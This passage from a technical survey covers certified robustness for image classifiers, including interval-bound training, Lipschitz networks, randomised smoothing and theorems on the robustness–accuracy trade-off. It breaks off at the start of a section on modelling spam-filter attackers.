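Certified training teaches a network to keep its intervals narrow. At each step, the procedure propagates a box around each training input, takes the worst margins that the intervals allow, and computes the usual loss from them. An attack algorithm may miss the worst input, whereas the intervals include it along with impossible ones, so

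attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ interval loss

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the attacks it finds, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, while certified training reduces an upper bound. The intervals that bound an untrained network's activations can be very wide, so designers start training with a small box of allowed input changes, or none, and enlarge it gradually.

Training on full intervals produces networks that are easy to certify but often inaccurate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares this approach with two widely used compromises. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss. SABR runs an attack first, then propagates a smaller box around the point it found. Both methods' losses may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so neither method proves anything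 during training, and any proof has to come from a separate verifier run on the finished network.

Certified accuracy depends on the model, but the choice of verifier also makes a large difference. For an MTL-IBP network with a clean accuracy of 80.11 per cent, a fast verifier certified 51.35 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. A slower type, which splits hard problems into cases and bounds each one, certified 63.24 per cent.

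Networks trained on tighter bounds have consistently done worse than those trained on intervals. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier work's explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise. Their method keeps the interval loss and replaces the attack loss. They first train a "teacher" network adversarially, then train a "student" to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones.

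### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A designer can also build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is known from the start. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. A single run is then enough to certify a prediction with a margin of 1 within an ℓ2 radius of 1/√2, or about 0.71.

It is hard to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 without shrinking the signal to nothing. Orthogonal matrices do this because they rotate or reflect their inputs, which preserves distances. Brau and colleagues note that the penalty in Parseval networks makes the weight matrices only approximately orthogonal, so it does not strictly enforce the limit.

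Many later designs compute the weights from unrestricted numbers, using a formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. For a two-by-two θ, the result is a rotation through an angle equal to the difference between the two off-diagonal entries. Training can change θ freely and the layer will still be a rotation. However, training must evaluate the formula in every layer at every step, which adds computation.

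*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) updates the orthogonal matrices directly. It removes the part of each training step that would break orthogonality, then applies the rest as a small rotation. Because the steps are small, a few terms of a series approximate the rotation well, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

A network that processes images also needs to combine neighbouring pixels, normally with a convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of those around it. Hu and colleagues prove that, on a single channel whose edges wrap around, a convolution preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices and shifts some of them horizontally or vertically.

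These simplifications let them train networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had 32 million or fewer. On 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent. Adding layers stopped helping at around 64 layers.

A known Lipschitz constant gives useful certificates only if training also produces large margins, so designers use losses that penalise small margins, such as the one by Tsuzuku and colleagues. This approach has not worked as well for transformers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

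### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's layers. It takes any classifier f, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, and defines a new classifier g that returns the class f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how stable g is. Suppose that under noise around x, f returns class A with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is the larger. Then g returns A for every input within an ℓ2 distance of less than

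R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With two classes, or if one rival class might have all the remaining probability, the radius becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is about 0.64.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst possible f. An attacker's change δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. We know only that f returns A on a set of points with probability at least p_A under the original noise, and want to know how small the probability of that set can become after the move. The set loses most if it consists of the points whose probability density falls furthest relative to where it started. For two Gaussians of equal spread, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst set is therefore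 everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The move brings the centre of the noise closer to that boundary by ‖δ‖, and the probability of A falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower the probability from 0.9 to no less than 0.61. The probability cannot fall to one half, where g's prediction might switch, unless the change has a length of at least 0.64.

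The worst case can occur, because f might have such a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues use this to show that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, describe the usual procedure:

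1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies of the input and choose the most common class, A.
2. Run f on a much larger, fresh batch of n noisy copies and count how many times it returns A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with the chosen confidence, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

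The second batch must be fresh because a class chosen for its high count in one batch tends to look more probable in that batch than it really is.

Sampling also caps the certified radius. If each noisy copy has probability p of receiving the label A, all 100,000 copies receive it with probability p^100,000. When they all do, the lower bound on p at 99.9 per cent confidence is the value that makes this probability 0.001, about 0.99993. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.81, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, however stable the classifier is. A million agreeing samples would raise the cap only to about 4.35σ. A larger σ also raises the cap, but the added noise hides more of the picture.

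The theorem holds for any classifier, but one trained only on clean images often makes erratic predictions under noise. Lin and colleagues show that such a classifier has much lower certified accuracy than one trained on noisy images, so in practice smoothing usually requires retraining.

Small changes to the voting rule can invalidate the proof. For example, a system might discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count only the rest. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a system that discards nine copies in ten. If A receives nine-tenths of the remaining votes, p_A appears to be 0.9, but the probability that a copy both survives and receives the label A is only 0.09. The theorem applies to that joint probability, because the share of copies that survive can change as the attacker moves the input. Khilji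 and colleagues found label changes inside the radii claimed for a published filter. Including the discarded copies in the total restores a valid certificate, though often a smaller one.

### Certified accuracy in current systems

The figures below are percentages. The CIFAR-10 results for both Lipschitz networks and the ImageNet result for BRONet come from training on synthetic images in addition to the standard set. BRONet is a 2025 design that Hu and colleagues compare with their own.

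| Method | Data | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training, Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 79.21 | 65.08 |
| Certified training, Melis and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| BRONet | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
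| BRONet | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 57 | 37 |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 44 | 12 |

Smoothing still leads on ImageNet at larger radii. At a radius of 1, the 2019 smoothing system certified 37 per cent of images, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certified 22.4 per cent. LipNeXt needs one run per image and its certificates are certain, whereas unlucky sampling gives a smoothing certificate a small chance of being wrong.

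Certified training has no comparable ImageNet results. Its usual large-scale benchmark is Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels. Melis and colleagues reached 40.06 per cent clean accuracy and 28.19 per cent certified accuracy on this benchmark, at an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255.

Small differences between certified training methods mean little, because results depend heavily on tuning. Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same tuning budget and compared the full range of trade-offs it could achieve between clean and certified accuracy. The older MTL-IBP then reached 30.67 per cent certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, above Melis and colleagues' figure, and 64.54 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about half a point below theirs. Retraining the same configuration from different random starting points changed results by a similar amount.

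Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has nearly stopped improving for perturbations of up to 8/255. Plain interval training, a 2018 method, reached 35.35 per cent after retuning, compared with 35.84 per cent for the newest method. The main exception is SortNet, a network with specialised 1-Lipschitz layers, which Melis and colleagues list at 40.39 per cent.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose their settings by looking at test results. Kaulen's team did the same for their main comparison, but when they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with settings chosen on separate data, nearly every trade-off was worse. The certificates remain valid, since each is a proof about one image, but published percentages overstate the share of new images that could be certified for such a network.

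### The price of 2,000 runs

According to Lin and colleagues, smoothing usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model for each input. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a baseline with 2,000 runs, 50 to choose the class and 1,950 to certify it. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, this baseline certified its answer for 70.06 per cent of images, and for 56.08 per cent the answer was both certified and correct. LipNeXt certified the correct answer for 41.2 per cent at almost the same radius with one run. Smoothing therefore scored about 15 points higher with about 2,000 times as many runs, although the models also differ in size and design.

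They argue that this is wasteful because most inputs to a deployed system are clean. They instead use a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the model's top score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a sample of typical inputs, using the smoothing theorem to allow for an attacker's changes. This limits the rate of false approvals, in which the test accepts an input after an attacker has changed its label. In the ImageNet experiment, they set the limit at 5 per cent of inputs.

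The one-run test, which takes 51 runs if those that choose the class are included, approved 56.11 per cent of images. Passing rejected images on to the full procedure raised the share approved to 72.35 per cent and the average number of runs to 829.

The method gives up a guarantee for the individual input. The 5 per cent limit is an average over future inputs and possible calibration samples, so a particular sample may give a worse rate. The limit is also a share of all inputs, including rejected ones. If the test approved 56 per cent of inputs and false approvals reached the limit, about 9 per cent of its approvals would be wrong. False approvals may also be more common for some classes or groups of users than for others.

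The guarantee also assumes that the clean inputs resemble the calibration sample. An attacker who can choose the starting picture may look for the kinds on which the test fails most often. This guarantee therefore suits a system that receives ordinary traffic with occasional tampering better than one whose attackers can choose the starting pictures.

### Certified and adversarial training on the same tasks

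In Melis and colleagues' experiments, each certified student has the same seven-layer design as its adversarially trained teacher, which allows a direct comparison. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, and all figures are percentages.

| Task | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
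| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78 | 33.16 | about 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Certified | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

The zeros are estimates, because Melis and colleagues stopped after the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The results show that little can be proved about the teachers, but they are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool them.

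At 8/255, the student's true accuracy under worst-case changes must lie between 35.84 and 36.69 per cent, while the teacher's could be anywhere up to 41.99. The student would be certain to be more robust only if a better attack lowered the teacher's figure by more than six points, to below 35.84. The student's accuracy on clean images is also almost 20 points lower. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, at a budget of 0.3 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the student lost only 0.58 points of clean accuracy and did slightly better than its teacher under attack.

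De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *How Robust Accuracy Suffers from Certified Training with Convex Relaxations*. On most of the image tasks they tried, certified training gave lower clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training, under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets. The newer methods have narrowed the gap at small budgets but have not closed it.

### The ℓ∞ limit in high dimensions

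Gaussian smoothing certifies that a prediction stays the same for any change to the input with ℓ2 length less than R, but an ℓ∞ attacker can change every number in the input at once. If a picture has d numbers and the attacker changes each by t, the change has ℓ2 length t√d. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same class probabilities would give a different answer. So unless the designer knows more about the classifier, smoothing cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than R/√d.

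An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, so √d is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 1 therefore protects the prediction against changes of only 0.66/255 to each pixel value, less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale. To cover the common ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the ℓ2 radius must be about 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the radius is capped at 3.81σ, so σ must be at least 1.6. In Cohen and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy had already fallen to 44 per cent at σ = 1.

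Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. But Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that if any kind of noise guarantees a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every possible classifier, its typical size in almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √d. Pixel values have a fixed range, so in a large enough image the noise overwhelms the content. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), Gaussian certificates converted from ℓ2 are among the best available for ℓ∞.

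These limits apply to smoothing that uses only the votes, not to interval bounds, which are computed from the weights. But converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ also weakens certificates from Lipschitz networks. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so LipNeXt's ℓ2 radius of 108/255 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of just under 2/255. LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent of images at that radius, while Melis and colleagues' network, trained for ℓ∞, certifies 65.08 per cent at 2/255.

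### Whether small norm balls are worth certifying

Supporters of certificates point to defences that looked strong until someone designed a better attack. Cohen and colleagues describe certified defences as a way out of this "cat-and-mouse game". Carlini and colleagues' argument for norms as a minimum standard also applies to certificates.

Certificates can also be useful while a system is running. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe a system that tries to certify each input it receives and withholds its answer when certification fails. If an attacker has moved an input by no more than r, a certificate of radius r around the altered input also covers the original, so the model must give both the same answer.

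Critics object that real attackers have no reason to stay within the budget. The copyright infringer described by Gilmer and colleagues can crop the film, and an attacker with a sticker can completely change a small part of a picture. Turning a black square of 20 by 20 pixels white affects less than 1 per cent of an ImageNet picture, but the change has an ℓ2 length of about 35, far beyond the radius of 3 at which smoothing certified 12 per cent of images. If the altered picture lies deep inside the region of the wrong class, the system will even certify the wrong answer.

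Training for certificates also lowers accuracy for every user, whether or not anyone attacks. The argument from minimum standards does not settle whether that loss is justified, because a model can resist attacks on an input without having a certificate for it. The adversarially trained teachers had almost no certificates, yet they resisted AutoAttack, the strongest attack tried, better than their certified students on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Selecting a model by certified accuracy alone would therefore have meant choosing the one that did worse against that attack.

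The case for certificates is therefore strongest where something outside the model limits how much an input can change. Kaulen and colleagues mention advisory systems for unmanned aircraft, for example. If such a system takes a few sensor readings with known error limits, engineers can set a realistic bound on the change, and a small network may be accurate enough to certify across that range. A public image filter has no such limit on its inputs, so a certificate rules out one easy kind of attack, and the filter's owner has to decide whether that is worth the extra mistakes on ordinary pictures.

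## Theorems about the accuracy cost of robustness

Melis and colleagues' certified networks made more mistakes on clean images than their adversarially trained teachers, and defended models tend to be less accurate than undefended ones. A better training method might remove this loss of accuracy, or the data might make it unavoidable. Theorems support each possibility, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about how far apart the classes are and how many examples are available for training.

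### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's robust error, the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause a wrong answer, into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error. Clean error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker's permitted changes to push them across. If a mail filter mislabels 3 per cent of emails and an attacker could push another 10 per cent across the boundary, its robust error is 13 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, penalises a version of each type of error.

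Reducing clean error can increase the error from correctly classified inputs that lie near a decision boundary. In one example, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and fall into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary. Its clean error and robust error are both 50 per cent, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

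In this example, the attacker is allowed to move an input into a stripe where the other label is correct, but robust error is still measured against the original label. The example therefore shows what happens when the attacker's budget is too large for the data. It does not show whether robustness reduces accuracy when the permitted changes are small compared with the differences between classes.

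### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which the perturbation budget is tiny compared with the magnitude of the most reliable feature. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d further features equals ηy plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small.

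The average of many weak features can predict the label well, even though each one alone is almost useless. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87 per cent of the time. If the reliable feature is right only 95 per cent of the time, a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely on the weak ones.

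An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the sign of their average matches the true label only 0.13 per cent of the time. The same budget is too small to flip the reliable feature, which is either +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier escapes this conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

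δ · p/(1 − p)

The proof depends on how the classifier treats disagreements between the features. Let B be the probability that it sides with the reliable feature when the weak ones come from the opposite class. Let A be the probability that it goes against both when they agree. On clean data, the weak features always come from the true class. The classifier therefore errs with probability A when the reliable feature is right and with probability B when it is wrong:

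clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

The attack makes the weak features come from the wrong class. The classifier is now correct with probability B when the reliable feature is right and with probability A when it is wrong:

accuracy under attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, the accuracy under attack is no greater than this, which proves the bound.

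With p = 0.95, the reliable feature is wrong on 5 per cent of clean inputs. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can follow it in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack, the reliable feature is right on 95 per cent of inputs but the weak features contradict it, and the classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19 per cent. At 96 per cent clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy is 76 per cent. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature has 95 per cent clean accuracy and 95 per cent robust accuracy.

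More data cannot help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. The attacker also needs no knowledge of the classifier, which Tsipras and colleagues suggest may help explain why attacks transfer between models.

They also showed that the training method matters in this setting. An ordinary support vector machine relies on the weak features and has a robust accuracy below 1 per cent. Training on the worst-case loss gives those features no weight, because each unit of weight on a weak feature adds only η to the average margin but lets the attacker remove at least 2η.

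Linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens showed a similar pattern. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain level. Real images therefore seem to contain weak features of this kind, but the experiment does not establish that a more flexible classifier would need those features to classify accurately.

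### The extra data that robustness needs

An accurate and robust classifier may exist but be hard to find. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes centred on θ and −θ, where θ has d coordinates with a typical size of 1. Each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation per coordinate is roughly proportional to d^(1/4).

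A single labelled example is enough for 99 per cent clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. For a fixed ℓ∞ budget ε of up to a quarter, robust accuracy takes more examples. About ε²√d are enough, but with fewer than about ε²√d/log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to 50 per cent, about the same as a classifier that gives every input the same label.

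The difference comes from the dual norm. Weights learned from one example are mostly noise, each typically about d^(1/4) in size, so their ℓ1 norm is about d^(5/4). On a clean input the noise largely cancels out, leaving a margin of about d. An attacker can align the change with the noise and lower the margin by about εd^(5/4). Averaging n examples divides the noise by √n, so the margin stays positive once n exceeds roughly ε²√d. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, √d is about 55.

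The penalty depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs in which every number is +1 or −1, like an image with only black and white pixels. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs no more data than ordinary learning. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which may be why the penalty is so small there. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but classified only 47 per cent of attacked test images correctly. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but other failures of generalisation could too.

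### Uncertain labels

Some pictures have no certain label, such as one in Zhang and Sun's *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) that looks like a cat but could be a dog seen from behind. The lowest error any classifier can achieve on such data is the Bayes error, and Zhang and Sun argue that requiring robustness raises it.

One argument compares the original data with a blurred version, in which each input moves to a random point within the attacker's budget and keeps its label. A classifier that is right everywhere within the budget is also right at a random point there, so robust accuracy cannot exceed the best possible accuracy on the blurred data. Blurring never reduces the overlap between classes, and on one synthetic dataset with two features it raised the Bayes error from 5.39 to 9.66 per cent.

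Zhang and Sun calculated that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 could not exceed 67.49 per cent at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The best published result by 2023 was 62.84 per cent, and Melis and colleagues later reported 65.08 per cent.

This figure is less reliable than the blurring argument. Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of each class by spreading some probability around every sample image, which already blurs the classes together. Their formula also measures errors near the boundary on the blurred inputs instead of the original ones, so in effect the perturbation is applied twice. Suppose two equally common classes sit entirely at 0 and 2.2, and an attack can move an input by at most 1. A boundary at 1.1 classifies both perfectly under attack, but the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 60 per cent.

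The 67.49 per cent limit is therefore better read as an estimate than as a proven ceiling. Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained teacher exceeded it, keeping 72.41 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Either a better attack would lower the teacher's accuracy, or the estimated limit is too low.

### Distances between the classes

If the classes lie far enough apart, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories such as "dog" and "bird".

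| Data | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.010 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. An attack can move two images to the same point only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget. For CIFAR-10, twice the budget is 0.062, less than a third of the smallest distance found.

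Yang and colleagues then proved that if any two inputs from different classes, anywhere in the distribution, are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. An input's own class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score.

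This classifier has perfect clean and robust accuracy, and its scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) extend the conclusion to certificates. They argue that when classes are separated, there is no theoretical need to choose between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification.

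### Accuracy lost to limited data

Robust training can reduce clean accuracy even when a perfect robust model exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. When several sets of weights fit the training data exactly, their learner chooses the set with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

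Suppose that the true weights on two inputs are (1, 0) and that the training data don't constrain either. A learner that picks the smallest weights that fit the data chooses (0, 0). If we add a correctly labelled example with inputs (1, 1) and output 1, the learner chooses (0.5, 0.5). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. This can raise the average squared error if the second input varies much more than the first. With independent inputs that have means of zero and variances of 1 and 9, it rises from 1 to 2.5.

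The extra example was correct, and the true model fits it perfectly. The harm came from the learner's bias toward small weights, combined with too few examples to determine them. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, so it may cause the same kind of harm. Enough data to determine every weight would remove the problem.

Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew, and suggest that the loss might vanish with unlimited data. By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when examples were scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they were plentiful.

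The two trends could be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, against a weak attacker, the gap can first grow and then shrink to zero as data accumulate. Against an attacker strong enough to change the true label, the gap persists even with infinite data. So we can't infer from either set of experiments where the gap would end up.

Unlabelled data can make up for some of the shortage of labelled data. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels extra inputs, and a second model trains on them for both accuracy and robustness. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's clean error is no higher than the first's and that its robust error equals its clean error. On CIFAR-10, using 500,000 unlabelled images recovered more than half of the clean accuracy lost to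 adversarial training and improved robust accuracy.

### Samples and the whole distribution

Yang and colleagues' theorem requires the classes to be separated across the whole distribution, but they could measure separation only in samples. They acknowledge this and argue that any close pairs from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They also dismiss Tsipras and colleagues' construction as unrepresentative because its classes overlap.

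Their measurement could not have detected that overlap, because samples in high dimensions lie far apart whether or not their distributions overlap. In the version with 10,000 weak features, each feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the ℓ∞ distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any feature. Among 50,000 samples, even the closest pair from opposite classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, far more than the budget of 0.06. These classes look very well separated by the test in the table, yet no classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can exceed 19 per cent robust accuracy.

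Raghunathan and colleagues offer a different reason to think that a robust and accurate classifier exists. People do not notice the usual perturbations, so a person is such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a robust classifier can have good accuracy, but not that it can reach the highest accuracy.

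Even if the classes were truly separated, a learner might not be able to find the robust classifier. Yang and colleagues' rule requires the distance to every possible member of each class, but a learner has only examples. A test photograph of a dog may be safely far from every cat in the training set and still be closer to one of them than to any training dog. Lange and colleagues describe an extreme case with exponentially many points that are all far apart and have arbitrary labels. A perfect robust classifier exists for every labelling, but knowing one point's label doesn't help predict the others, so learning can require exponentially many examples.

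### A robust learner for Gaussian data

To rule out such cases, Lange and colleagues assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. They consider classifiers for which the probability that an input lies within ℓ2 distance r of the decision boundary is at most Kr, for every r. A single flat boundary has a small K, while a boundary with many folds has a large one. Let opt_K be the lowest clean error among classifiers that meet this limit, and let α be the extra error that the user will accept. Their algorithm learns a classifier with

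clean error ≤ opt_K + α

and at most a constant times Kr of the inputs within distance r of its boundary. By Zhang and colleagues' equation, its robust error is at most the sum of the two. The labels may be noisy, and no classifier needs to fit them perfectly.

Earlier algorithms could match opt_K by fitting a polynomial to the labels, but the polynomial's boundary might run close to a large share of the inputs. Checking for this by finding the polynomial's highest and lowest values around each input is NP-hard in the worst case. Lange and colleagues avoid the search by giving the polynomial an extra input, a, that roughly represents distance from the boundary. They require the polynomial to increase with a at least as fast as it can change when x moves in any direction. Its values at a = −r and a = r then bracket every value it can take at a = 0 within distance r of x. The algorithm keeps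 the average gap between these two values small. Unlike a global Lipschitz limit, this allows a steep slope where few inputs lie. The algorithm enforces the requirement only approximately and smooths the polynomial to compensate.

The running time is

d^Õ(K²/α² + K⁴r²/α⁴)

where Õ leaves out logarithmic factors. When Kr is no more than about α, this becomes d^Õ(K²/α²). That matches, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, a lower bound for learning the same class without any robustness requirement. The lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, a broad group that learn from averages over the data. In this setting, then, robustness adds little to the computation that learning already takes. The algorithm is still far from practical. With K = 1 and α = 0.1, the exponent is about 100 before constants and logarithms, and 3,072 to the power of 100 is about 10^349.

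The error opt_K is the lowest among classifiers that are themselves robust, and a non-robust classifier may be far more accurate. The result therefore does not fully answer whether accuracy and robustness conflict under Gaussian data, although Lange and colleagues present it as an answer. Suppose the label depends on one coordinate and alternates in stripes of width 0.01. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no errors, but its K is about 200. With K = 2, a classifier could follow the stripes for only about 1 per cent of inputs and would do little better than guessing on the rest. The theorem would then guarantee only that the learner's error is close to 50 per cent. Raising K allows opt_K to fall towards the error of the best unrestricted classifier, but it also permits more inputs near the boundary and lengthens the running time.

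## Theory of anticipation: modelling the attacker and detecting attacks

A perturbation budget limits how far an attacker can move an input, but it doesn't account for what the attacker gains or loses by moving it. A spammer wants to sell something, so changes that weaken the advertisement lose sales, and some disguises lose more sales than they gain by getting past the filter. A defender who knows these gains and losses, even roughly, can predict the likely changes and adjust the classifier to them. Even without such predictions, the defender may still be able to reject altered inputs because they look unusual.

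### The spammer's cheapest disguise

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter uses naive Bayes, a method that estimates how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail and multiplies these ratios to get one for the whole email. In one of the paper's settings, the filter's owner gains 1 point for each correct decision and loses 1 for each missed spam email and 10 for each blocked legitimate one. Blocking an email therefore raises the owner's expected score only if the email is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The spammer gains 20 points for each delivered email and loses 1 for each added word.

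The method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary naive Bayes filter on mail that nobody has disguised.
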